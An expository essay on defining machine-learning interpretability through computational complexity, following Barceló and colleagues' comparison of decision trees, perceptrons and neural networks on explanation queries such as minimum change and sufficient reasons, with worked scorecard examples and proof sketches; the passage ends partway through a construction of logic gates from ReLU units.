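# Defining interpretability by computational complexity, and whether simple models are more interpretable

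## Simple models, black boxes and the complexity of a question

In machine learning, interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a trained model turns its inputs into outputs. Researchers commonly place linear models, which add up weighted features, and decision trees, which run through a series of simple tests, at the interpretable end of a spectrum. They place neural networks, which use layers of arithmetic and are often called black boxes, at the other end. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes these three as the extremes of the spectrum. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) treats the ranking as folklore that the field repeats without a principled notion of interpretability to support it.

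The ranking matters because people may use it to choose models for high-stakes decisions. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urges people to use inherently interpretable models for such decisions, for instance in criminal justice and healthcare, instead of black boxes with separate explanations.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, objected that "interpretability" has no agreed meaning, and that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on the meaning one picks. Someone who calls a model transparent may mean that a person could work through every step of the calculation from the input and parameters in reasonable time (simulatability), that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation (decomposability), or that the training procedure is well understood.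 Linear models are more transparent in the third sense, because their training provably converges to a unique solution, while deep networks offer no such guarantee. In the other two senses, the answer depends on the model. Nobody can simulate a linear model with enough features, and a model that uses heavily engineered features is hard to decompose. Even a weight that looks intuitive can mislead. For example, the association between flu risk and vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

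A decision tree can grow very large while the number of tests from its top to a decision stays small, so a person may be able to check one decision without understanding the whole model. Lipton concluded that deep trees, unwieldy rule lists and high-dimensional linear models could all be less transparent than a compact neural network. A defender of the folklore that simple models are more interpretable might reply that the fair comparison is with a network of the same size or accuracy. But the usual slogan doesn't include that condition, and a defender who adds it has mostly accepted Lipton's request that anyone making a claim about interpretability first fix a specific definition.

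Barceló and colleagues define interpretability in terms of computation. They pick precise questions about a model's decisions and ask how hard it is for a computer to answer them. This requires an exact description of the models and a theory of what makes a question hard.

### Four classes of model

A classifier here is a function $f:\{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$ from $n$ yes/no features to a yes/no output. For example, a lender's model might take three features of an applicant (has a steady income, has existing debts, has a guarantor) and return "approve" or "reject". Real features are often numbers, but Barceló and colleagues accept the restriction to yes/no features because it simplifies the theory and still covers several practical cases. Bassan and colleagues report that many of their results also hold for real-valued inputs. A model class is a family of classifiers with the same form of representation.

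A *decision tree* starts at a node that tests one feature, and each answer leads along a branch to another test or to a final output. The lender's tree first rejects applicants with no income. It then approves those with no debts, and approves those with debts only if they have a guarantor.

A *free binary decision diagram*, or FBDD, works like a decision tree, except that branches may merge. "Free" means that no path tests the same feature twice. Merging can make a model much smaller. Take the rule "approve if an odd number of the features are yes". A tree for this rule needs a separate path for every combination of answers, so with 20 features it has over a million leaves. An FBDD needs at most two nodes per feature, one for an even count so far and one for an odd count. Barceló and colleagues define a decision tree as an FBDD whose branches never merge, so any question that is easy for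 all FBDDs is also easy for trees, and any question that is hard for trees is also hard for FBDDs.

A *perceptron* is a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds the results and a constant $b$, and outputs yes exactly when the total is at least zero. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, the rule

$$2\cdot\text{income} - \text{debts} + \text{guarantor} - 2 \ge 0$$

approves precisely the applicants whom the lender's tree approves. One function can therefore have a representation in several model classes, and the theory is about the representations: the same question about the same function may be easy to answer from one and hard to answer from another.

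The last class is the *multilayer perceptron*, a neural network of the plainest kind. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the ReLU function, $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which replaces negative numbers by zero. The final unit outputs yes if its own sum is at least zero. (In training, such networks usually end in a smooth function instead of this sharp step, but a trained classifier decides by the number that goes into that function, so nothing is lost.) A perceptron is a network with no layers in between. Those layers add real power, as a small example makes plain. The network

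$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2-1) - 1 \ge 0$$

says yes when exactly one of two features is present. No perceptron can do this. It would need $b<0$ to reject the input with neither feature, and both $w_1+b\ge 0$ and $w_2+b\ge 0$ to accept the inputs with one. Adding the last two gives $w_1+w_2+b\ge -b>0$, so it would also accept the input with both.

Complexity theory measures effort against size, so each representation needs a size. Barceló and colleagues measure a decision diagram by its number of edges, and a perceptron or network by the number of digits needed to write all its weights and constants.

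### Easy problems and hard ones

These models are all quick to run on a single input, but questions about many inputs can take much more work. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model ever approves an applicant who has no income. The auditor could try every combination of the other features, but $n$ binary features have $2^n$ combinations, which is 8 for three features and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred. Computational complexity theory studies when there is a faster method than trying every combination.

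The theory measures a method's running time at size $n$ by the worst case, which is the longest the method takes on any input of that size. A method runs in *polynomial time* if this worst case grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Sorting a list, for example, can be done in polynomial time. At $n=100$, a method that needs $n^2$ steps takes ten thousand steps, while one that needs $2^n$ steps would take a machine that does a billion steps a second about forty trillion years. Computer scientists call a problem *tractable* if a polynomial-time method solves it, and they write P, or PTIME, for the class of tractable yes/no problems. A few hard inputs can make a problem intractable, so a proof that some question is intractable for neural networks in general does not show that it is intractable for any particular network.

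*NP* is the class of yes/no problems in which every yes answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, illustrate the idea with Sudoku, where finding the solution can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. The standard example is satisfiability, or SAT, which asks whether any assignment of values to the yes/no variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. Such an assignment serves as the proof and is easy to check, but finding one may mean searching through $2^n$ candidates for a formula with $n$ variables.

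For problems in *coNP*, the no answers have short proofs. The matching example is whether a formula is true under *every* assignment. One assignment that makes the formula false proves that the answer is no, but nobody knows how to give a comparably short proof for every yes answer.

The second level of the polynomial hierarchy is one step above NP and coNP. Its main class is $\Sigma_2^p$ (read "sigma-two-p"), and the typical question has the form "is there a choice such that, whatever happens next, the result holds?" For example, suppose two players share the variables of a formula, and the first player sets hers before the second sets his. The question is whether the first player can choose values that make the formula true whatever the second does. A yes answer has no obvious quick check, because even when the first player's choice is known, confirming that no reply makes the formula false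 is itself a coNP problem. Formally, $\Sigma_2^p$ contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could also get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. Its complement, $\Pi_2^p$, covers questions of the form "for every choice, is there a reply that makes the result hold?"

The class *#P* ("sharp-P") contains counting problems. One example is #SAT, the counting version of SAT, where the task is to find how many satisfying assignments exist rather than just whether there is one. Counting can be hard even when existence is trivial. For example, given a set of items with known weights and a bag with a weight limit, the empty selection always fits. But counting all the selections that fit, a problem called #KNAPSACK, is among the hardest problems in #P.

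A *reduction* from one problem to another is a polynomial-time translation of any instance of the first into an instance of the second whose answer gives the answer to the first. A problem is *hard* for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and *complete* for the class if it also belongs to the class. SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for SAT would yield one for every problem in NP. A completeness result fixes where a problem belongs because hardness sets a lower limit on its complexity and membership sets an upper limit.

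In increasing order of difficulty, the classes are P, NP, $\Sigma_2^p$ and #P, with coNP and $\Pi_2^p$ at the same levels as their mirror images, NP and $\Sigma_2^p$. The last step compares yes/no problems with counting problems, but Barceló and colleagues note that using PP, a related class of yes/no problems, resolves this mismatch. Computer scientists believe that the complete problems of each higher class lie outside the lower classes, but nobody has proved this for any of the steps. If P equalled NP, then coNP, $\Sigma_2^p$ and $\Pi_2^p$ would also equal P, and any difference between model classes that rests on those separations would disappear.

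This foundation is respectable but conditional, because it assumes that P and NP differ. According to MathWorld's *Millennium Prize Problems*, the question was still open in late November 2026, though Basu and Sabin report that most computer scientists expect the two to differ. In a November post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) said he was 96 per cent confident that they do. His confidence had dropped from 97 to 95 per cent when AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture that 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, takes exponential time in the worst case. It rose to 96 when the two companies' systems proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, are different.

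The refutation of ETH does not undermine every claim that something is hard to compute. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that solves 3-SAT, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time that grows more slowly than any true exponential. But such growth can still outrun every polynomial, so NP-complete and #P-complete problems are still complete and, as far as anyone knows, intractable. The refutation has had no practical effect so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out from OpenAI's own parameter choices that its algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which includes every input that any computer could store. We may be unable to infer from a theorem about growth how hard a problem is at the sizes people meet, whether the theorem gives a fast algorithm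 or rules one out.

### Problems that are hard only in part

NP-completeness is a coarse classification because it relates difficulty only to the size of the whole input. Often one part of the input stays small in practice, so it matters whether the difficulty is confined to that part. *Parameterised complexity* is the branch of complexity theory that studies this, and Barceló and colleagues explain it through two problems about graphs, which are networks of points connected by lines.

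In the first, vertex cover, the question is whether some $k$ points touch every line, as when a town wants to watch every street with cameras at $k$ junctions. In the second, clique, the question is whether some $k$ points are all joined to one another, like $k$ guests at a party who all know each other. Both problems are NP-complete, but vertex cover has a simple method. Any street that is not yet watched needs a camera at one of its two ends, so the method picks such a street, tries both ends, and repeats. Each try uses up one of the $k$ cameras, so there are at most $2^k$ branches, and the total time is about $2^k$ times the size of the graph. For ten cameras that factor is about a thousand, whether the town is large or small. A problem is called *fixed-parameter tractable* when, as here, the exponential growth is all in $k$.

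Nobody has found a similar method for clique. The obvious method tries every group of $k$ guests, and the number of groups grows roughly as $n^k$, where $n$ is the size of the graph. Among a thousand guests there are more than $10^{23}$ groups of ten. Most researchers believe that no method for clique can confine the growth to $k$. This belief used to follow from ETH. The refutation of ETH does not contradict it, but it now has to be assumed separately. Parameterised complexity has a hierarchy of classes believed to be intractable, W[1], W[2] and so on, and clique is complete for W[1]. Barceló and colleagues use a related hierarchy to compare shallow networks with deep ones, because the ordinary classes do not distinguish them.

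The other refinement concerns the size of numbers. To write down one million takes seven decimal digits, or twenty binary ones, so a short input can contain very large numbers, and a method whose running time grows with the *value* of a number may be exponential in the length of the input. #KNAPSACK is the classic case. Let the items have whole-number weights $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and let the limit be $L$. Write $c(i,t)$ for the number of selections from the first $i$ items that weigh exactly $t$. Each selection either leaves out item $i$ or includes it, so

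$$c(i,t) = c(i-1,\,t) + c(i-1,\,t-s_i),$$

where the second term is zero if $s_i$ is larger than $t$. A computer can fill in a table of these values row by row, starting from the single empty selection, and then add up the last row. This takes about $n \times L$ steps. If $L$ is a thousand, the job is trivial. If $L$ has forty binary digits, the table needs around a trillion columns, and twenty more digits make it a million times wider. A method like this runs in *pseudo-polynomial time*: polynomial if one measures the numbers by their value, exponential if one measures them by their digits.

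Counting the inputs that a perceptron accepts is the same kind of problem, with the perceptron's weights as the items. If the weights are small whole numbers, as in a scoring sheet that adds two points for a steady income and subtracts one for debts, the table stays short and the count is easy. If the weights run to dozens of digits, no known method is fast in every case.

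## Defining interpretability by the cost of answering questions

Barceló and colleagues begin with the explanations people want when a model decides against them. In their example, a journal lets a machine-learning system accept or reject papers. An author whose paper it rejects might learn that it would have accepted the paper with a better motivation and two fewer formulas, that it rejects every paper of more than ten pages in small type, or that it accepts only 5% of papers that cite nothing from the journal. Each explanation is the answer to an *explanation query*, a precisely stated question about a model, usually about why it gave a particular output on a particular input.

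A small scorecard makes the queries concrete. A lender gives an applicant four points for a steady income ($x_1$), two for savings ($x_2$), two for a guarantor ($x_3$) and one for being an existing customer ($x_4$), and accepts anyone with at least five points:

$$4x_1+2x_2+2x_3+x_4\ge 5.$$

This is a perceptron with $b=-5$. The applicant in question has all four features, so the input is $(1,1,1,1)$ and the score is nine.

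### Four queries

The *minimum change* is the smallest number of features that must change to change the model's output. Formally, the query takes a model $M$, an input $x$ and a number $k$, and the answer is yes if some input $y$ differs from $x$ in at most $k$ features and $M(y)\ne M(x)$. Our applicant could lose any single feature and still have five points, so the answer for $k=1$ is no. Losing the income and any one other feature would bring the score to four or less, so the answer for $k=2$ is yes, and the minimum change is two.

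The number $k$ turns "find the smallest change" into a yes/no problem, which is the kind of problem that complexity classes such as NP contain. Anyone who can answer the yes/no version can find the minimum by trying $k=1,2,3$ and so on until the answer is yes. If the yes/no version is hard, then finding the minimum is hard too.

The other queries involve inputs with some features left open. A *partial instance* gives each feature the value 0, the value 1 or no value, and its *completions* are all the full inputs that agree with it wherever it has a value. A partial instance is a *sufficient reason* for $x$ if $x$ is one of its completions and the model gives every completion the same output as $x$. For our applicant, income and savings are a sufficient reason, because they bring six points, which is enough to avoid rejection whatever the values of the other two features.

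The query *checking a sufficient reason* takes a model, an input and a partial instance, and the answer is yes if the partial instance is a sufficient reason for the input. The answer is yes for $\{1,2\}$, the partial instance that fixes features 1 and 2 at the applicant's values. It is no for $\{2,3\}$, because savings and a guarantor give only four points and the lender would reject an applicant who had nothing else.

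The *minimum sufficient reason* query takes a model, an input and a number $k$. The answer is yes if the input has a sufficient reason that fixes at most $k$ features. No single feature is worth five points, so the answer for $k=1$ is no. For $k=2$ it is yes, because there are three sufficient reasons with two features, $\{1,2\}$, $\{1,3\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. The set $\{2,3,4\}$ is also a sufficient reason, with exactly five points, and removing any of its features would leave too few points. It is therefore *subset-minimal*, but it is not minimum because the two-feature reasons are smaller. Someone who starts with all four features and removes those that are not needed, beginning with the income, ends up with $\{2,3,4\}$ and misses the smaller reasons.

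The *completion count* takes a model and a partial instance and returns the number of completions that the model accepts. If $x_1=1$ and the other features are open, the scorecard accepts seven of the eight completions, rejecting only the applicant who has a steady income and nothing else. If the other features are independent of one another and each is equally likely to be present or absent, an applicant with a steady income has a seven in eight probability of acceptance. Real applicants rarely fit these assumptions (people with steady incomes tend to have savings), so the count describes the model more than it describes real applicants.

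Most of these notions are older than the 2020 paper by Barceló and colleagues. Logicians call a sufficient reason an implicant, and a subset-minimal one a prime implicant. A conference reviewer of the paper pointed out that complexity theorists call a sufficient reason a certificate.

### The same function as a tree

A decision tree that tests the features in order represents the scorecard's function with seven tests and eight leaves:

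```
x1 = 1?
├─ yes: x2 = 1?
│   ├─ yes: accept
│   └─ no: x3 = 1?
│       ├─ yes: accept
│       └─ no: x4 = 1?
│           ├─ yes: accept
│           └─ no: reject
└─ no: x2 = 1?
    ├─ yes: x3 = 1?
    │   ├─ yes: x4 = 1?
    │   │   ├─ yes: accept
    │   │   └─ no: reject
    │   └─ no: reject
    └─ no: reject
```

All four queries have the same answers on the tree as on the scorecard, because the answers depend only on which inputs the model accepts, but the work of finding them is different. To count the accepted completions with $x_1=1$, a reader of the tree adds up the completions covered by the three accepting leaves in the upper half, which gives $4+2+1=7$. A reader of the scorecard has to work through combinations of points.

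A minimum sufficient reason is easier to find with the scorecard than with the tree. The reader adds up the applicant's features in order of their points, highest first, until the total reaches five, which takes two features. This doesn't work with the tree, where a branch may include unnecessary tests. Our applicant's branch stops after two tests, but the branch for $(1,0,0,1)$ runs through all four, although income and being an existing customer are enough.

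### The definition

With four features, anyone can answer all of these queries by hand from either representation. Barceló and colleagues compare how the work grows. Let $Q(C)$ be the problem of answering query $Q$ when the model comes from class $C$. By their Definition 1, a class $C_1$ is *strictly more c-interpretable* than a class $C_2$ with respect to $Q$ if there are complexity classes $K_1$ and $K_2$ such that

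$$Q(C_1)\in K_1,\qquad Q(C_2)\ \text{is hard for}\ K_2,\qquad K_1\subsetneq K_2.$$

The last condition means that $K_2$ contains all of $K_1$ and that the complete problems of $K_2$ lie outside $K_1$. For example, $K_1$ could be P and $K_2$ could be NP. The "c" stands for "computationally" in *Additive Models Explained* (2025), one of several later papers that use the definition. A proof that one class ranks above another combines a method that answers the query for every model in $C_1$ within the limits of $K_1$ with a reduction showing that the query for $C_2$ is at least as hard as every problem in $K_2$.

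The phrase "with respect to $Q$" matters because a small change in the query can change the result. Subercaseaux gives an example in *Interpretabilidad de modelos de inteligencia artificial con garantías formales*, a Spanish-language account of the work by one of its authors. Minimum change is tractable for both trees and perceptrons when the query is about changing the fewest features. If some features cost more to change than others, as getting a steady income costs more than opening an account, and the query is about the cheapest change instead, it becomes NP-complete for perceptrons but stays tractable for trees. On the scorecard, if changing the income costs five and changing anything else costs one, the cheapest way to turn our applicant's acceptance into a rejection is to change the three other features, at a cost of three. Finding the cheapest change means weighing points against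 costs, which is the same difficulty as packing a bag with a weight limit.

For a fixed query, the definition gives a partial order. If trees rank above one class and that class ranks above another, then trees rank above both, but many pairs are unranked. Two classes tie if the query is complete for the same complexity class on both. They are also unranked if the query is NP-complete for one and coNP-complete for the other, since neither NP nor coNP is believed to contain the other. There is an overall ranking across queries only if the results agree, and Barceló and colleagues found that trees rank above perceptrons on at least one query and below them on at least one other.

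Subercaseaux considers it an advantage that the definition only compares classes of models. It can be used without saying how interpretable any one class is, just as complexity theorists can often prove that one problem is at least as hard as another without knowing exactly how hard either is.

The order is also coarse, because it ignores any difference that a polynomial-time translation can remove. For example, a program can merge an ensemble of neural networks, which is a group of networks that decide jointly, into one larger network in polynomial time. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) uses this to prove that, for any explanation query whose complexity class is closed under polynomial-time reductions, single neural networks are not strictly more c-interpretable than ensembles of them. A hundred networks voting together may still be harder to understand than one, but this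 definition cannot be used to show it.

The complexity comparison is asymptotic, so it implies nothing about models of any particular size. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the standard illustration that a method taking $1.00000001^n$ steps is exponential, yet in practice would be much faster than a polynomial one taking $n^{10000}$. He replies that such running times are rare, and that "polynomial" has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to equate the two. That is a reasonable defence of the classification as a rule of thumb, but it is less useful to someone judging a single model of known size.

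The comparison also depends on P and NP being different. If they were equal, the only differences that might remain would be in counting completions, because nobody has shown that P = NP would make counting easy.

### A table with a row for every input

We can test the definition on a class of models it was not designed for, full truth tables, where the model is a list of all $N=2^n$ inputs with the output for each. The scorecard's truth table has 16 rows.

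Finding a minimum sufficient reason is the hardest of the four queries for trees, but it is easy for tables. For each of the $N$ sets of features, a program searches the table for a row that agrees with $x$ on those features but has a different output. If there is none, the set is a sufficient reason, and the program keeps the smallest one it finds. This takes $N$ passes over $N$ rows, so the time is at most quadratic in the size of the table. A faster program looks up only the rows that agree with $x$ on the chosen features, which total $3^n$, or about $N^{1.585}$, over all the sets. In *Algorithms for Boolean Function Query Properties*, Aaronson credits Czort with a method that finds the size of the largest minimum sufficient reason over all inputs in about $N^{1.585}\log N$ steps.

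For decision trees, the minimum sufficient reason query is NP-complete. So, if P and NP differ, truth tables are strictly more c-interpretable than decision trees with respect to this query. Trees are not strictly more c-interpretable than tables on any of the other queries, because a program can turn a table into a tree with one leaf per row in polynomial time, so any polynomial-time method for trees also works for tables.

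It is hard to accept that a table is highly interpretable. With 30 features the table has more than a billion rows, and a loan officer who received it would understand very little. Tables rank high because the theory measures time relative to the size of the model. A table already has a row for every possible input, so searching through all of them counts as fast, even though writing out the table takes time exponential in the number of features.

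Darwiche and Marquis had avoided this problem in *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2002) by measuring tractability and succinctness separately. They compared more than a dozen ways of representing yes/no functions, including FBDDs, by which queries each one supports in polynomial time and by how compactly it can represent a function relative to the others. An explicit list of the accepted inputs is among the most tractable, but it is the least succinct in a chain of six that includes FBDDs. They advised system designers to decide which operations an application needs and then pick the most succinct representation that supports them all. They also distinguished representations that people should be able to read and write from those intended for computation, and remarked that the most powerful of the second kind do not suit human readers. They treated tractability as useful for computation and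 did not claim that it would help a person.

Definition 1 could be restricted to comparing classes of similar succinctness. This would exclude truth tables, but it would also exclude the folklore comparison between decision trees and neural networks, because a neural network can be exponentially smaller than any equivalent decision tree. It seems better to keep the definition and always report model size alongside it.

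### A class with one member

The second hard case is a class that contains a single neural network, with a thousand yes/no features and a trillion weights. There are finitely many inputs ($2^{1000}$), partial instances and useful values of $k$, so the complete list of answers to all four queries is finite. A program with this list built in can answer any query by looking it up. Since the network never changes, the lookup time has a fixed upper limit, so it counts as constant time. Nobody could ever compute or store the list, but the theory requires only that the program exist.

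All four queries are therefore in P for this class. If P ≠ NP, a class containing one enormous, opaque network is strictly more c-interpretable than the class of decision trees with respect to minimum sufficient reasons. The same argument works for any finite class, including the class of all networks small enough to fit on existing computers.

*Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (Costa, 2018) explains that the complexity of a problem always concerns a whole family of instances, which is why theorists who study chess replace the 8-by-8 board with an $N$-by-$N$ one. The ordinary board has finitely many positions, so a list of the best moves would in principle settle the game in constant time, but that doesn't make chess easy.

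Every asymptotic definition has this feature, and Barceló and colleagues apply theirs only to infinite classes, so it would be unfair to count this case against them in particular. But it does limit what anyone may infer from their theorems. A bank can't use Definition 1 to determine whether its own network is more interpretable than its own tree. It can infer that, if P and NP differ, no general-purpose tool will answer certain queries quickly for every network.

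### A correlation with folk wisdom

Barceló and colleagues present their results as a study of how far a formal notion of interpretability correlates with folk wisdom about a subjective one. They do not claim that their notion is the right one, since most definitions of interpretability refer to people and are partly subjective. They also concede that their comparisons depend on the queries they chose. They leave developing a more robust theory that doesn't rely on specific queries as a challenge for later work.

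Three of the four authors took a step in that direction with *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (2021), which introduces FOIL, a logical language for stating many different queries. The paper also shows how much the choice of query matters. An input is stable if changing any single feature leaves the output the same. On the scorecard, $(1,1,1,1)$ is the only accepted input that is stable. A user might naturally ask whether a partial instance has a completion that is both stable and accepted, but simple queries of this kind can be NP-hard even for decision trees.

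Subercaseaux explains why the group wanted a formal definition instead of relying on experiments with people. An experimenter has to choose a criterion, such as how well participants predict a model's next output, and that choice is a definition of interpretability that others may dispute. The result also depends on the participants and models used, just as a race between two programs on one machine does not settle which algorithm is more efficient. This is a fair point about single experiments, but the group also chose a criterion when it picked its four queries, and a theorem about those queries doesn't involve people.

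The reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, raised similar doubts. One of them asked why a sufficient reason should have to be minimum, and gave the counterexample of rules that list several conditions, any one of which is enough. The scorecard can be written as such a list: accept anyone with an income and at least one other feature, or with all three of the others. The list is easy to read. For an accepted applicant, the shortest condition that the applicant meets is a minimum sufficient reason. For a rejected applicant, it is the smallest set of missing features that blocks every condition on the list, and finding that set is NP-hard in general. So for a model that most people would call interpretable, this query can be easy or hard to answer depending on whether the applicant was accepted or rejected.

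In their rebuttal, Barceló and colleagues answered that anyone can pad a sufficient reason with superfluous information, and that among reasons without padding, the most succinct is arguably better. The first point supports only subset-minimal reasons, such as $\{2,3,4\}$, which contains no padding but is not minimum. Preferring the minimum depends on the second point, that two features make a better explanation than three, which is plausible but is a claim about readers. Barceló and colleagues thought the counterexample worth further study but had no space to discuss it.

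Another reviewer objected that the paper links interpretability to complexity by definition, without analysing whether the link is adequate. The authors replied that the subjectivity of interpretability was their main motivation, and that the match between their results and informal views in the literature was preliminary evidence for the link. According to the meta-review of Barceló and colleagues' paper, two referees were strongly in favour and one rated it marginally below the acceptance threshold. The meta-review recommended acceptance because the paper makes relevant contributions to formalising interpretability and the rebuttal had dealt with most of the criticism.

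However, if agreement with the folklore is the evidence that c-interpretability measures something like interpretability, then c-interpretability cannot also be independent evidence that the folklore is true. The agreement is also easier to get than it looks, because neural networks can imitate any logical circuit efficiently, so many questions about their behaviour are bound to be hard. One reviewer remarked that the higher complexity for networks was not surprising. The comparison left out truth tables, for which the definition conflicts with common sense.

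## How decision trees, linear models and neural networks compare

Barceló and colleagues determined how hard each of the four queries is for FBDDs, perceptrons and multilayer perceptrons:

| Query | FBDDs and decision trees | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
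| Completion count | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The easy entries in the first column hold for decision trees because every tree is an FBDD, and Barceló and colleagues proved the one hard entry for trees directly. They describe most of their proofs as routine or already known, except those for minimum sufficient reasons in trees and in networks. Even the routine proofs show which properties of a representation make a query easy or hard.

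### Working up from the leaves of a tree

To find a minimum change in a decision diagram, a program can start at the leaves and work up. Suppose the model accepts the input $x$. The program gives each node $u$ a number $c(u)$, which is the fewest features below that point that must change for the input to end at a rejecting leaf. A rejecting leaf gets 0, and an accepting leaf gets $\infty$ because nothing below it can change. If $u$ tests feature $i$, and its branches for the values 0 and 1 lead to $u_0$ and $u_1$, then

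$$c(u)=\min\big(c(u_{x_i}),\; 1+c(u_{1-x_i})\big).$$

Keeping the input's value for feature $i$ leads down the input's own branch and adds nothing to the count of changes, while changing the value leads down the other branch and adds one. The number at the top node is the minimum number of changes.

In the scorecard's tree, the applicant who has all four features and keeps the income is rejected only after losing the other three, so that branch gets 3. Without the income, losing any one of the others is enough, so that branch gets 1. At the top, the program adds 1 for losing the income and takes the smaller of 3 and $1+1$, so the minimum change is two features. The program visits every node once, so its running time is linear in the size of the diagram.

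The method relies on the diagram being free, meaning that no path tests the same variable twice. If a path could test income twice, the program might select one that requires the applicant to have an income at one test and none at the other, which is impossible.

A similar pass counts completions. It gives each node the share of completions that the model accepts from that point on, which is 1 at an accepting leaf and 0 at a rejecting one. If the partial instance fixes the feature that a node tests, the node takes the share of the matching branch. If the feature is open, half the completions go each way, so the node takes the average of its two branches. For the scorecard's tree with only the income fixed, the shares from the bottom up are $\tfrac12$, $\tfrac34$ and $\tfrac78$, so the model accepts seven of the eight completions.

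The share at the top also shows whether a partial instance is a sufficient reason for an accepted input, which is true exactly when that share is 1. Barceló and colleagues check this more directly by deleting every branch that contradicts the partial instance and seeing whether all the leaves that can still be reached have the same label.

To change an output, a program needs only one path to a leaf of the other kind, so at each node it can keep the better branch and discard the other. A sufficient reason, by contrast, has to work on every path that the features left open allow, and the same feature may appear on many of those paths. The smallest reason for one branch may share no features with the smallest reason for the other, even though a slightly larger reason would work for both. So the program can't build the smallest reason for a node from the smallest reasons for its branches.

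Barceló and colleagues prove the hardness by a reduction from the dominating set problem on graphs whose arrows never form a loop. This problem is NP-complete. An example is deciding whether an office can get news to everyone by telling just $k$ people, if each of them passes it on to certain more junior colleagues, who pass it no further.

The reduction turns the office into a decision tree with one feature per person. The tree tests people from the most junior to the most senior for as long as the answers are 1. At the first 0, it switches to testing the colleagues who would pass the news to that person, and accepts if at least one of them has a 1 and rejects otherwise. If every answer is 1, it accepts. No path tests anyone twice, because the colleagues who would inform a person are more senior and so have not been tested yet. The tree has at most about $n^2$ tests for $n$ people.

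Now take the input in which everyone has a 1. A set of people is a sufficient reason for its acceptance exactly when telling those people reaches the whole office:

- If the set reaches everyone, fix its members at 1 and let the others vary. The first person with a 0 is outside the set, so someone in the set would inform them, and the tree accepts.
- If the set misses somebody, give that person a 0, everyone more junior a 1, and everyone more senior who is outside the set a 0. The tree stops at the missed person, finds only zeros among their informants, and rejects.

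A fast method for finding minimum sufficient reasons in decision trees would therefore give a fast way to solve the office's problem, and so every problem in NP. The query is also in NP, because a proposed reason can be checked quickly.

The difficulty comes from asking for the smallest reason. A program can find a subset-minimal reason in a tree by dropping features one at a time and checking whether the rest still suffice, and *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) confirms that a simple polynomial-time method exists. But finding a reason close to the smallest is still hard, even if the reason is allowed to fail on some completions. According to *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023), it is NP-hard to distinguish cases where a very small set of features almost guarantees the output from cases where every set that does even moderately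 well contains almost all the features.

### Sorting the features of a perceptron

A perceptron measures all its features on one scale, so a program can rank them. Let $x$ be an accepted input with total $T=\sum_i w_i x_i+b\ge 0$. Barceló and colleagues define the importance of feature $i$ as

$$\Delta_i=\begin{cases} w_i & \text{if } x_i=1,\\ -w_i & \text{if } x_i=0,\end{cases}$$

which is how far the total falls if feature $i$ changes. To find a minimum change, a program changes the features in order of importance, largest first, until the total is negative. No other choice of the same number of features lowers the total further, so the first success is a minimum. If the program runs out of features with positive importance before then, no change can reverse the decision. For a rejected input it does the same in the other direction.

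The same ranking produces a minimum sufficient reason. When some features are open, the worst completion gives each of them whichever value makes the total lower. The lowest possible total is therefore

$$T-\sum_{i\ \text{open}}\max(0,\Delta_i),$$

and the fixed features are a sufficient reason exactly when this number is at least zero. So checking a sufficient reason takes a single sum. To find a minimum one, the program starts with everything open and fixes features in order of importance until the number reaches zero.

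The lender's rule $2\cdot\text{income}-\text{debts}+\text{guarantor}-2\ge 0$ is an example with a negative weight. An applicant with an income, no debts and a guarantor has a total of 1. The income has importance 2, and the guarantor and the absence of debts each have importance 1. With nothing fixed, the lowest total is $1-4=-3$. Fixing the income raises it to $-1$, and also fixing the absence of debts raises it to 0. Having an income and no debts is therefore a minimum sufficient reason.

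Ranking does not help with counting, because it identifies the best and worst completions but not how many of the others reach the threshold. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting is hard by a short reduction from #KNAPSACK. Given items of weight $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and a limit $L$, they build a perceptron with weights $s_1,\dots,s_n$ and constant $-(L+1)$, which accepts exactly the selections whose total weight exceeds $L$. The number of selections that fit is then $2^n$ minus the number of completions the perceptron accepts when every feature is open, so a fast way to count completions would also give a fast way to count knapsack solutions.

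### Building formulas from ReLU units

The hardness results for networks all rest on one construction. When the inputs are 0 or 1, a few ReLU units can compute the basic operations of logic:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{NOT } x &= \mathrm{relu}(1-x),\\
x_1 \text{ AND}\dots\text{AND } x_m &= \mathrm{relu}\big(x_1+\dots+x_m-(m-1)\big),\\
x_1 \text{ OR}\dots\text{OR } x_m &= \mathrm{relu}\big(1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x_1-\dots-x_m)\big).
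\end{aligned}$$

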